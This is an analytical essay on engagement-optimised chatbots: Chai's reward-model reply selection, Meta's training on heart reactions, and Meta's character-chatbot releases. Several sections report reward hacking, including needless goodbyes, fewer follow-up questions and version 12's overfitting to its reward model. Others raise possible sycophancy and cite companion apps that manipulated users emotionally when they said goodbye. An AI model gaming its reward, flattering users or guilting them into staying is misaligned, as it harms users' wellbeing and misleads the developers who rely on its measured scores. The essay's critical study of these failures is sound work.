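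Nearly every signal made the chatbot ask for more information. With three of them, the share of replies that asked off-topic questions rose from 3% to 8%. Questions are an easy way to get users to reply, as they were for the Q-learning chatbot. The researchers also tried to predict how many more messages a user would send in the conversation, but could not train an effective classifier.

### Chai's reward model

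*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* describes how Chai Research tried to increase engagement and retention on its commercial app, where millions of daily users talked to characters presented as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The researchers assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and be more likely to return. They used GPT-J 6B, an open language model with six billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary conversational data had made it bland.

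To avoid paying annotators, they derived pseudo-labels from what users did. The first kind marked whether the conversation continued. They labelled the last *K* replies in each conversation 0 and the earlier ones 1. With *K* = 2, a conversation with twelve replies gives ten positive examples and two negative ones. The second kind labelled a reply 0 if the user pressed the button for a different version, and 1 otherwise. The third used star ratings, which the app requested for about 5% of replies, and labelled a reply 1 if it received at least a chosen number of stars.

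The continuation label needs no effort from the user, but it counts every ending against the chatbot, even when the user stops for an unrelated reason, such as their bus arriving. Users who did not pay could send at most 70 messages a day, and conversation lengths spike at that number. If a user who reached this limit did not resume the conversation, the chatbot's last two replies would have counted as failures even though the user wanted to continue.

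The reward model was usually a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth of the chatbot's size. The chatbot generated four replies to each message and sent the one that the reward model scored highest. Generating 16 replies instead of four lengthened conversations by about another 14% but required four times as much computation. Each second of added delay shortened conversations by about 3%, so the researchers kept to four.

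Selecting replies in this way limits how much more common a given remark can become. If GPT-J would make a guilt-inducing remark once in a thousand replies to some message, choosing the best of four can raise that to at most about four in a thousand. Reinforcement learning has no such limit because it changes the chatbot's own probabilities, and with a weak KL penalty it could make the remark routine. The researchers named proximal policy optimisation as a later step, so their 2023 results do not show how it would have affected the conversations.

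### What the A/B tests measured

The researchers first compared mean conversation length with and without each reward model over about twelve hours. They then tested promising versions on new users for thirty days, with at least 10,000 users in each group. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, compared with 5 points for a tenfold increase in the size of the reward model.

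In their summary, the researchers report that mean conversation length rose by up to 70%, "which translates to" a rise of more than 30% in retention. Those two figures do not belong together. One thirty-day test compared three versions with the unfiltered chatbot:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in mean conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
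| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version with 30% higher retention had conversations only 17% longer. The version that lengthened conversations most raised retention least, about half as much as the version that hardly lengthened them. The difference between the last two rows is within the margins of error, which are about 4.5 points each way. All the changes are relative to a baseline that the researchers do not give. If 10% of new users had still been active after a month, for example, a 30% increase would raise that to 13%.

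This result also casts doubt on how they judged explicit feedback. Reward models trained on star ratings lengthened conversations by less than 10%, and the researchers gave no retention results for them. But the model trained on requests for another reply lengthened conversations by only 3.6% and raised retention by a quarter, so models trained on ratings might also have raised retention. One drawback of the ratings was that 84% were four stars, the maximum. Teaching the reward model to avoid one-star or two-star replies helped more than teaching it to recognise four-star replies, which barely helped.

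Mean conversation length also leaves out the heaviest users. On one day in October 2022, the app recorded 531,044 conversations. Half lasted ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% ran past 500 messages and 0.1% past 5,000. A few very long conversations can skew the mean, so the researchers counted only those of up to 100 messages. That makes statistical sense, but it excludes roughly 6,000 conversations of more than 500 messages, where one would look first for reliance on the chatbot.

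The company, now called Chai AI, has since moved from selecting replies to training the policy. Chai AI's *Post Training to Achieve SOTA MoE* (2026), a June press release, reports that the reinforcement learning algorithm GSPO raised day-30 retention by 4%. The gain is presumably over a model the company had already tuned, so it is not comparable with the 30% figure from 2023. The newest model handles about a billion messages a day.

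Chai has also announced safety measures. In March, Chai AI (2026) described classifiers that detect signs of suicide or self-harm, a minimum age of 18, and stronger age checks in Australia. In July, while Apple was reviewing the app for its App Store, Chai AI (2026) quoted its founder, William Beauchamp, as wanting to delight customers and protect their long-term wellbeing. The same release describes Chai as "designed to be the most engaging social AI". These are the company's own accounts. A self-harm classifier may help in a crisis, but it would not detect users who talk to the app every night and wish they didn't.

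### When longer use leaves the user worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, ask how an operator that sincerely wants happy users could still harm them by maximising engagement. They compare the operator to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping the host would take it away. In their model, a person has an impulsive side, which responds to whatever comes next, and a reflective side, which thinks ahead. They treat the reflective side's preferences as what the person really wants. The model describes feeds of posts and videos, but it can also apply to a chatbot's replies.

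While the reflective side is interested, each reply is worth *v* on average. Reading it takes time that would be worth *W* elsewhere. After each reply there is a probability *q* that the reflective side wants another. There is also a probability *p* that the reply hooks the impulsive side, in which case the person carries on regardless. The expected number of replies *T* and the expected net benefit *S* are

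$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}\qquad\qquad S=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term of *T* is the number of replies the person wanted. The second is the number they read beyond that, each of which brings a loss of *W* and no benefit. If *S* would be negative, the person's reflective side does not open the app.

Suppose *W* = 1 and, at first, *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9, with nothing to hook the impulsive side. The person reads ten replies and gains 0.5 from each. The operator then tries some changes:

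| Version | *v* | *q* | *p* | Replies read | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 1.5 | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to put down | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Takes longer to get to the point | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 4 |

In an A/B test, the second and third versions would both lengthen sessions by 40%, although one raises the user's benefit from 5 to 7 and the other cuts it to 1. The fourth version doubles session length without appealing to impulse, because the user needs more replies to get what they came for. A chatbot that keeps asking slightly irrelevant questions might have this effect.

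If the operator keeps increasing *p*, sessions grow to 15 replies, where the net benefit is zero. With any further increase, the user stops coming, or goes "cold turkey" in the paper's terms. This would puzzle an operator who had watched engagement rise with every change. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising the user's benefit if no content is very hard to put down and all of it has about the same value.

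### What a return visit shows

Chai's researchers could reply that their users came back. A person who reopens an app a month later has had time to reflect, and people generally return to what they value. The model partly supports this, because in it the user's reflective side decides whether to visit. Retention is therefore better evidence of benefit than session length. Even the version of Chai trained only to keep conversations going raised retention by 12%, which would be surprising if users had regretted most of the extra time.

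However, returning shows only that the expected benefit is above zero. The user of the hard-to-put-down version gains 1 instead of 5 and still comes back. The model also depends on people predicting their own behaviour accurately. At *p* = 0.9 the net benefit would be −4, but someone who still expected the original version would open the app and read 19 replies. Many visits may come from a notification or habit, without any reflection.

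Using a chatbot can also change the value of the alternatives. Kleinberg and colleagues leave out how past consumption affects what a person later gains from consuming or abstaining, which is central to economic models of addiction. Suppose the user of the hard-to-put-down version lets friendships lapse, so that an evening without the chatbot is worth half as much and *W* falls from 1 to 0.5. The formula then gives a net benefit of 8 instead of 1. The user has more reason to return because the rest of life has become worse, not because the chatbot has improved, but an operator would see this as loyalty.

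To tell these cases apart, an operator would need to ask users questions, such as how long they had meant to stay. In the hard-to-put-down version, users would want ten replies and read 14, and the operator could infer from the four unwanted replies that *p* is 0.8. The operator should not aim only to minimise the gap between intended and actual use, since someone who never opens the app has no unwanted use. The operator could also ask people in both arms of an A/B test whether their time was well spent. If sessions are longer in the new version but users rate their time as less well spent, the extra engagement is probably unwelcome.

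Comparing versions matters because satisfaction within one version can mislead. In the hard-to-put-down version, sessions of 30 replies leave the user about 4 points better off on average, while sessions of ten replies leave the user slightly worse off. Very long sessions mostly occur when the user's reflective side wants them. An operator who looked only at this version would see that its longest sessions were among its best but miss that the change had cut the average benefit from 5 points to 1.

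Survey answers share some of the weaknesses of ratings, since few people respond and a lonely user may sincerely call every evening well spent. Experiments that change how much people use a system avoid some of these weaknesses. An operator could give a random group of users reminders to take a break. Under the model, reminders shorten sessions considerably when the replies make it hard to stop, and make little difference otherwise. Kleinberg and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who stayed off social media for a while were no less happy, and some seemed happier. A similar trial with a companion chatbot could measure mood and contact with friends during the break, which would help show whether people had kept returning because they valued the chatbot or because they had come to depend on it.

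## Meta's assistant trained on heart reactions

Chai's developers rewarded their chatbot for keeping people in conversation. At Meta, Han and colleagues instead used heart reactions. Users of the company's assistant, Meta AI, can hold a finger on a reply and choose a heart emoji. Hearts are explicit feedback in the sense that people give them deliberately, although the researchers call them implicit. It is less clear what people are judging, because many hearts come at the end of a conversation, where they may be a response to the whole exchange or just a way of saying goodbye.

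### Why Meta chose hearts

Hearts appear on only about 0.1% of messages, but Meta has enough traffic to use them. Han and colleagues also wanted a signal that was clearly positive or negative and that correlated with long-term satisfaction. They admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes", but they checked this one against data.

The researchers had no direct measure of long-term satisfaction, so they used retention, counting users as retained if they were active between days 8 and 14 after first using the assistant. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome vary with other quantities, and controlled for factors such as how many prompts the user sent on the first day. When the share of first-day replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for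 thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. If 20% of users would normally be retained, 8% higher odds would correspond to a retention rate of about 21.3%.

Ten percentage points is a very large difference for such a rare reaction. It is the gap between a newcomer who gives a heart to one reply in ten and one who gives none. The most successful model in the study raised the overall heart rate by 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused retention, the regression would predict an increase of only about 0.02% in the odds of retention. Hearts may not cause retention, since a person who enjoys friendly small talk may both give hearts and come back, whatever the assistant writes.

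Choosing hearts this way also makes engagement part of the reward. Meta used retention to help decide which reaction to train on, though not in the training itself. A signal that identified good advice equally well among people who returned and people who no longer needed the assistant would have failed this test.

### Predicting a heart

The reward model was a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. Its input was the user's latest message, the reply and up to ten turns of the conversation. Han and colleagues trained it on a million examples, with the same loss used for thumbs-up feedback.

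Only about 1 in 1,000 messages received a heart, so a model that always predicted "no heart" would have been right 99.9% of the time. The researchers therefore upsampled the hearts, including far more than occur naturally, until they made up 10% of the training examples. This inflates the model's predictions, so a reply with a true one-in-a-thousand chance of a heart would score about 10%. The inflation does not affect which of several replies scores highest.

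On 5,000 later conversations, the model ranked a randomly chosen reply with a heart above a randomly chosen reply without one about 85% of the time. Some of this accuracy may come from the user's message, since a reply to warm thanks is more likely to get a heart whatever its content. During training, the model has to compare different answers to the same message, which is harder.

Han and colleagues tested part of this problem with a public dataset in which annotators had chosen between two replies to each prompt. They kept one reply from each pair at random and labelled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 otherwise. A reward model trained on these single replies was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on pairs, so a model can learn to compare replies without paired training data. However, real hearts depend on the prompt, while the random choice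 made these labels independent of it. The experiment therefore does not show that a reward model can separate the effect of the prompt from the quality of the reply.

The researchers also checked whether the model could predict how a new version of the assistant would change the rate of heart reactions. They had it score the replies of ten past versions to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the average scores with the changes that A/B tests had recorded. The correlation was 0.95, but with only ten versions, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. Meta had not optimised any of the ten for hearts, so the test could not show whether the predictions would stay accurate for a version trained to score well on the model.

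The reward model had two other clear weaknesses. Users sometimes gave hearts to factual answers they believed to be correct, but the model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. It scored empathetic, emotional messages and farewells highest, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. It also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because people rarely give a heart when a chatbot refuses their request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to correct this.

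### Three training runs

Han and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The helpfulness and safety models had learned from annotators' choices between pairs of replies. To combine the three, they adapted a method that *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) introduced for training on several objectives at once.

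Each reward model had its own set of prompts. For example, the safety prompts were meant to provoke harmful answers, while the heart prompts came from real use of the assistant. For each prompt, the policy generated four replies and was trained, with a KL penalty, on the one that the matching reward model scored highest. A run took about 10,000 steps, or one or two days on 256 high-end graphics processors.

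The three runs differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0 in the baseline run, 0.1 in the "moderate" run and 0.3 in the "aggressive" run. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. Meta then assigned users at random to the three resulting models, with at least a million prompts for each. The heart counts in the table are calculated from the paper's approximate baseline of 0.1%.

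| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

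Replies received heart reactions 9.7% more often with the moderate model and 28% more often with the aggressive one. The larger increase amounts to 280 more hearts per million replies, for a total of 1,280. The remaining replies received no heart, so the test provides little direct evidence of what users thought of them.

The predicted scores rose by 18% and 33%. Both are higher than the real increases, but within the researchers' margins of error. The reward model therefore seems to have still predicted hearts reasonably well, even after the policy had trained against it.

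Those margins are too narrow, however. Meta randomised users, but the significance test treated each prompt as independent, as if each came from a different person. An enthusiastic user may give several hearts in one evening. In *Confidence intervals for AB-test*, Dubarry (2015) measured the effect of this mistake on data about clicks on search pages. He simulated 500 A/B tests between two identical versions, treating every display as independent. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference of zero only 59% of the time, and the true standard deviation in his example was about twice what the formula implied.

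If the same doubling applied to hearts, the aggressive model's gain would still be significant (p ≈ 0.003), but the moderate model's would not (p ≈ 0.29). By a rough calculation, the moderate model's reported p-value of 0.034 would rise above 0.05 even if only one in ten of the people who gave a heart gave a second one.

### The cost in helpfulness and safety

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% with the moderate model and 16% with the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model trained on pairs learns only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score would leave those differences unchanged but shrink the 16% drop to about 2%. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a more meaningful measure by converting score gaps into preference rates. If the reported scores are on the formula's original scale, an annotator would prefer the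 baseline's reply to the aggressive model's about 56% of the time, based on a gap of 0.25 points, and to the moderate model's about 52% of the time, based on a gap of 0.07.

It is also uncertain how much of the decline was caused by hearts. The researchers found that hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated, so the two rewards should often have favoured the same replies. But the reward weights add up to 1 in the baseline run and 1.3 in the aggressive run, so helpfulness falls from 70% of the total to 54%. Han and colleagues think some trade-off is unavoidable when the training budget is fixed. Another run that gave the extra 0.3 to a harmless objective, such as consistent punctuation, would have shown how much helpfulness the model loses from training on it less.

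On prompts designed to provoke safety violations, the violation rate rose by 1.4 percentage points with the moderate model and 1.3 with the aggressive one. If the test set had 1,000 prompts, a difference of that size could easily be chance, and tripling the weight on hearts did not make it larger. But an increase is what one would expect from a reward model that gives refusals low scores.

In the paper's introduction, Han and colleagues describe an increase of up to 28% in hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the model with the 28% increase lost the most helpfulness. They prefer the moderate model as a healthier balance.

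### Learning to say goodbye

The aggressive model also began ending conversations for no reason. If a user typed gibberish, it might say goodbye and wish them well, then do the same after each of the next two messages. In another example, a user greeted the assistant after some earlier conversation. The baseline model asked how it could help, while a heart-trained model wrote that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day.

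The timing of hearts explains this behaviour. A typical user gets what they came for, thanks the assistant, receives a friendly farewell and puts a heart on it. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The user may have been pleased with the earlier help rather than the farewell, but the reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts. When the policy wrote four replies, one containing a goodbye therefore had an advantage. Training on the highest-scoring reply made goodbyes more likely in later replies, including in conversations that had barely started.

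Only the heart model scored replies to the heart prompts, so nothing in that step penalised a goodbye for being unhelpful. Helpfulness training on other prompts could discourage needless goodbyes only indirectly. "Bye" appeared in 0.72% of the baseline's replies, 2.0% of the moderate model's and 2.8% of the aggressive model's. Both heart-trained models also ended about half as many replies as the baseline with a follow-up question such as "How can I help you further?"

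Selecting replies that users were likely to answer had made BlenderBot ask more questions, whereas training on hearts made Meta's assistant ask fewer. Users are less likely to heart a question because it keeps the conversation open. A chatbot can make either change without getting better at recognizing whether the user wants to continue.

Asking fewer questions may sometimes be good for users, particularly those who find it hard to stop chatting. But Han and colleagues give an example where the question seems to matter. When a user said their day was going badly, the baseline's reply ended by asking what was on their mind. The reply with the higher heart score left out that question, added that tough times are temporary, and offered a list of resources. The list could help someone in serious distress, but someone who had a bad day at work might have preferred to be asked about it.

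Thumbs-up ratings have a similar bias. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a later paper on Meta's character chatbots, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and they link this to the sycophancy seen in ChatGPT.

### Where the extra hearts came from

The most noticeable effect of the training was more goodbyes, but these probably account for few of the extra hearts. The aggressive model said "bye" in about 21,000 more replies per million than the baseline. If those replies received hearts at twice the average rate, as in the training data, they would have added about 21 hearts per million replies, out of a total increase of 280.

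Most of the rest probably came from a change in tone. Han and colleagues found that the heart-trained models wrote more cheerfully and used more exclamation marks, and a separate sentiment classifier rated their replies as more positive. The average length of the replies hardly changed. Among the ten most common uses of the assistant, the heart rate rose most in role-play and conversations with characters, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship.

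A warmer tone can improve these conversations, and someone who gives a heart to a kind message has presumably enjoyed it. But a pleasant reply can also be bad for the user. For example, a woman who describes an argument with her partner may give a heart to a reply that takes her side, even though one that asked what he had said would have been better for her. The study does not measure sycophancy, so it is unclear whether the heart-trained models took the user's side more often or were only nicer in general.

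The same policy answers everyone, so the change in tone also affects people who don't want a companion. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together needs a correct answer above all. The heart model could hardly distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so it would tend to score a warm, mistaken reply above a dry, accurate one. Only the helpfulness and safety rewards would counter this, and they have less influence on training when hearts are given more weight.

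### Proposed remedies

Han and colleagues found that the simplest way to limit the problem was to try several weights and keep one without visible reward hacking. They saw no repeated goodbyes from the moderate model, but it still said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline and asked half as many follow-up questions. A developer who looks only for bizarre conversations will miss this milder form of the problem.

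They suggest it would be better to reward hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score. If a user writes "hello" and the policy produces both a greeting and a goodbye, the goodbye may have the higher heart score, but it would fail the helpfulness requirement, so the policy would be trained on the greeting. If the user had written "thanks, good night", the goodbye would be helpful and would pass. The framework that Meta adapted can include such requirements. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) describes it as maximising reward subject to constraints on the replies and an upper limit on the KL divergence.

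This should work well against needless goodbyes, which an annotator would easily recognise as unhelpful. It would work less well against subtle flattery, because the helpfulness model learned from annotators who judged replies without knowing what happened to the user afterwards. A reply that encourages a weak business plan might score highly on both models.

Han and colleagues also propose larger reward models, cleaner training data and better tools for finding out how a policy has changed. Such tools would be useful because users rather than researchers decide what earns a heart, so developers cannot predict from guidelines what the policy will learn. A more accurate heart model might stop giving a farewell credit for the help that preceded it, but it would still reward flattery that users like.

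Lastly, the researchers suggest training on other signals, such as retention or trust. Training on retention would directly target engagement, and they warn that retention is hard to model because it develops over a long period. Trust is closer to what users need, but increasing it helps them only if the assistant is trustworthy. A user who receives the warm but mistaken answer about the two medicines, for example, would be safer trusting it less.

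## Fifteen versions of Meta's character chatbots

Han and colleagues used retention to decide whether hearts were worth training on. Nie and colleagues, another team at Meta, aimed directly to increase how widely and how deeply people engage with the company's character chatbots. They describe fifteen versions of the model behind the chatbots, released between March 2024 and March 2025.

The characters belong to AI Studio, which Meta (2024) began opening to the American public on 29 July 2024. Users gave a character a name, personality, tone and avatar, then chatted with it or shared it on Instagram, Messenger or WhatsApp. One early character was a stress ball that helps people get through the working day. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 generates the characters' replies based on their written descriptions.

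### One development cycle

Engagement is a statistic about what many people did over a week, so it doesn't directly show how to change a particular reply. Nie and colleagues compare their work to climbing a hill whose shape they can estimate only near where they stand. In each cycle, they make a new estimate and take one step.

Each cycle starts with conversations that people had with the current version. The team filters them for privacy and safety and removes near-duplicates. It then balances the rest so that at least 10% are opening exchanges, because first impressions matter, and no character supplies more than 3%. It also balances short conversations against long ones, partly for "power user retention".

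Annotators then read a character's description and the conversation so far, and choose the more engaging of two replies. Some judge finished conversations, while others chat with the character and judge each reply as it comes. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases. The team discards pairs that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't learn to prefer replies just because they are long or full of emojis.

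Because these annotators judge how engaging a reply is, they give Meta a cleaner estimate of its goal, not an independent check on it.

The main reward model learns from annotators' choices under the Bradley–Terry assumption. By the end of December 2024, it picked the reply annotators preferred in 75% of comparisons from finished conversations and 65% from live ones, where guessing would give 50%. It goes out of date quickly. A model trained on data up to September picked the preferred reply in only 50.3% of October's live comparisons. The team therefore adds new judgments and retrains the reward model as the chatbot changes.

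In training, the chatbot first learns to imitate replies that were chosen by best-of-N sampling and whose scores pass a threshold. This stage also uses data on safety and on features such as image generation. The team then makes some small corrections before applying reinforcement learning, for which it settled on a variant of GRPO, an algorithm that compares each reply's score with those of other replies to the same prompt.

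The choice of prompts had a larger effect than the choice of algorithm. In an A/B test, GRPO raised breadth by 1.5% compared with the previous algorithm. Taking prompts from the newest version's conversations instead of older ones raised breadth by 1.6% and depth by 10.6%.

To find difficult prompts, the team chooses those whose candidate replies vary most in score. It doesn't choose the prompts with the lowest scores, because this reward model's scores are comparable only within a prompt. Longer conversations scored lower, so choosing the lowest scores over-represented role-play and romantic prompts fourfold.

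Finally, versions that pass the offline tests and safety review go into a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each group.

### Breadth and depth

Nie and colleagues define both measures for "units" and "periods", presumably users and days. Let Y_{i,d} be 1 if user *i* engages on day *d* and 0 otherwise, and let |D| be the number of days. For a group of *n* users,

$$\text{breadth}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}Y_{i,d}\right)\qquad\qquad \text{depth}=\frac{\sum_{i} S_i}{\sum_{i} A_i}$$

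Here S_i is the user's total engagement during the test, and A_i is 1 if that total is above zero and 0 otherwise. The researchers do not specify the unit of S, but their appendix mentions "total sends", so the unit is probably messages sent. Breadth is the average share of days on which people engage. Depth is the average amount of engagement among those who engage at all. The reported lift is the percentage difference between the new version's group and the baseline's.

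Suppose four users are in a seven-day test. The first sends 60 messages over five days, the second sends 12 over two days, the third sends 3 on one day, and the fourth never opens the app. Breadth is 8 active days out of 28, or 28.6%, and depth is 75 messages divided by the three active users, or 25. The table shows how three changes would affect these figures.

| Change | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|
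| None | 28.6% | 25 |
| The third user stays away | 25.0% (−12.5%) | 36 (+44%) |
| The first user sends 120 messages over the same five days | 28.6% (no change) | 45 (+80%) |
| The fourth user sends one message | 32.1% (+12.5%) | 19 (−24%) |

When the third user stays away, depth rises by 44% although nobody writes more, because the average now covers only the two heavier users. Depth therefore has to be read together with breadth, but even together they cannot show whose use has grown. If the first user doubles her messages, depth rises by 80%, as it would if all three active users wrote 80% more. An operator worried about reliance would need to distinguish between those cases.

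### The eight public releases

The team developed the first seven versions before the launch, relying mainly on annotators. Annotators preferred each new version to the previous one only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, but the small improvements added up. The model's win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 38.5% for version 2 to 46.2% for version 7.

Meta released the next eight versions to the public. The table gives each version's lift with its approximate 95% margin of error. The win rates show how often the reward model ranked the new version's reply above the old version's on the same prompts. The first win rate is for conversations with ordinary users, and the second is for internal conversations with contractors and staff.

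| Version | Release | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users | Win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Aug 2024 | −0.38% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | Sep 2024 | +1.73% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | Sep 2024 | +2.09% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | Oct 2024 | +4.47% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | Nov 2024 | +0.05% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
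| 13 | Jan 2025 | +2.12% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | Feb 2025 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | Mar 2025 | +0.41% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of the eight releases improved both breadth and depth, according to the figures in Nie and colleagues' appendix, although they write that seven did. Breadth fell in version 8, and depth fell in version 12. Only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 improved on both measures by more than the margin of error.

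Some of the early gains came from new image features rather than from training the chatbot's conversation with the reward model. Version 9 was the first to let users ask a character for an image, and the researchers credit this feature with a 1.7% rise in breadth, nearly all of that version's gain. In version 10, characters began to send images unprompted, which the researchers call the main driver of engagement in that release.

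If each test compared a version with the one before it and every gain lasted, the eight results would compound to about 21% more breadth and 74% more depth. But people may chat more during a version's first week just because it is new, and a seven-day test cannot show whether the effect lasts. The researchers say the growth in engagement over this period was not entirely due to the model.

### What went wrong with version 12

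Version 12 had the highest win rate of any release on user conversations, but it was the only one to lose depth. Nie and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to the reward model. Training had pushed it towards kinds of reply that received high but unreliable scores from the reward model.

A rough calculation supports them. Suppose the reward model agrees with annotators on 75% of comparisons, and its mistakes are as likely to favour the old version as the new one. For version 12 to win 70.7% of comparisons under the reward model, annotators would have to prefer its replies about 91% of the time. No earlier version had come close to that against its predecessor. Many of version 12's wins must therefore have been mistakes by the reward model, as expected if the policy had learned to exploit it.

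Meta had a second reward model to help catch this. It evaluates both replies together instead of scoring each separately, but it also missed the problem, giving version 12 a win rate of 66.8%. Both models were trained on the same annotators' choices, so they probably shared some of the same errors. The internal conversations gave a better warning, because the reward model scored the old version higher on them.

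The researchers also blame heavy use of emojis, but the data in their appendix offer little support for this. Emojis appear in 16.7% of replies from version 12, compared with 20.2% from version 10, which did well. In a separate experiment, they hid all emojis from the reward model, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Correcting the reward model is therefore not always enough, and the team now also cleans the training prompts.

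### The 65% ceiling

After version 12, the team decided that a new version's win rate should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%. It also treats a large gap between the user and internal win rates as a warning. The ceiling has a similar purpose to a KL penalty, but it limits how much the policy improves as measured by the reward model, rather than how far the policy moves.

Nie and colleagues say that versions 13 to 15 kept to these limits, but version 14's win rate on user conversations was 68.1%, above the 65% limit. Elsewhere they give the limit as 70%. Enforcing the 65% limit would have blocked versions 11 and 14, two of the three most successful releases. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes version 12 from the others much better, since it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. With only one clear failure, though, there is too little evidence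 to say where either limit should be.

A high win rate was not a reliable sign of success either. Across the eight releases, the correlation between the win rate on user conversations and the gain in depth is only about 0.1, and for breadth it is about 0.5. Eight releases are too few for a precise estimate, and the reward model changed between them, but the A/B test seems to have been indispensable.

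The ceiling protects Meta against a reward model that overestimates engagement. It does not limit how far the chatbot can drift over many releases, because each win rate compares a version only with its predecessor, and modest changes in the same direction could add up to a large one.

The ceiling also doesn't protect users from harmful replies that keep them talking. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes a working paper, co-authored by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, on companion apps that answered users' farewells with emotionally manipulative messages. The messages kept users talking longer and sometimes increased engagement after the goodbye as much as 14-fold. If one of Meta's characters learned to do this, its win rate might be an unremarkable 58%, and the A/B test would record an increase in depth. The team investigated version 12 because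 engagement fell, but a version that increased engagement by making people feel guilty about leaving would have looked like a success.

### Four biases in users' reactions

Meta also trained smaller models to predict what users would do after a reply, including whether they would give a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart, write feedback, or continue the conversation within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues found four biases that made these models unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

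The researchers call one problem delayed feedback. If a user asks a character for a friend's birthday present idea and the character asks what the friend likes, the user will probably answer without rating the question, then give a thumbs-up later when the character suggests a present. A model trained on these ratings learns that concrete, wordy answers earn approval rather than clarifying questions, even though the question may have improved the suggestion.

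Ending bias and confounding context also occurred with Meta's heart reactions. Ending bias arises when people rate replies as they leave, and it taught the assistant to say goodbye needlessly. With confounding context, the model relies too heavily on the mood of earlier messages.

The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varies between uses of the product, such as romantic role-play and image generation. If 90% of the ratings in one kind of conversation are positive and only 60% in another, a reward model can predict ratings fairly well by recognising the kind of conversation, without learning what makes a reply good. This can affect training because a reply can change the kind of conversation, even though all the candidate replies to a prompt start from the same one. For example, if romantic role-play has the higher ratio, a character could score better by starting to flirt during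 a chat about films.

Collecting more ratings would not remove these biases, because they come from when and why people react. Meta therefore used two of the signals, thumbs-up and continuing the conversation, only as additional scores when selecting replies for the chatbot to imitate. The researchers also cite version 12's failure as a reason for this decision, which suggests that version 12 may have been trained directly on such signals.

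This reduces the influence of the signals without removing it, since the chatbot still learns from the selected replies. It also keeps a reward close to the one Chai used, which counted a reply as good when the conversation continued. The signals also gave no obvious warning about version 12. In a small study, the scores for both signals rose between versions 7 and 12 and largely agreed with the main reward model.

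### What Meta measured besides engagement

Nie and colleagues describe AI Studio as a place for entertainment, social connection and "well-being". They measured many things about the characters' replies but report no measure of users' well-being.

According to the appendix, the chatbot refused 48.8% of harmless requests in user conversations in version 9 and 20.4% in version 15. (The main text instead describes a fall from over 20% to under 5%.) A language model also rated replies for preachiness, cooperation and positive sentiment. The share of positive replies rose from 47.3% in version 1 to 63.0% in version 8. The appendix gives no later figures, so it is unclear whether the characters became even more positive during the releases that raised engagement most.

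Most users benefit from fewer needless refusals and less lecturing, but these measures could also penalise a reply that a user needs. If someone tells a character that they have been skipping meals to lose weight, a concerned reply may come across as preachy, while a cheerful one would count as cooperative and positive.

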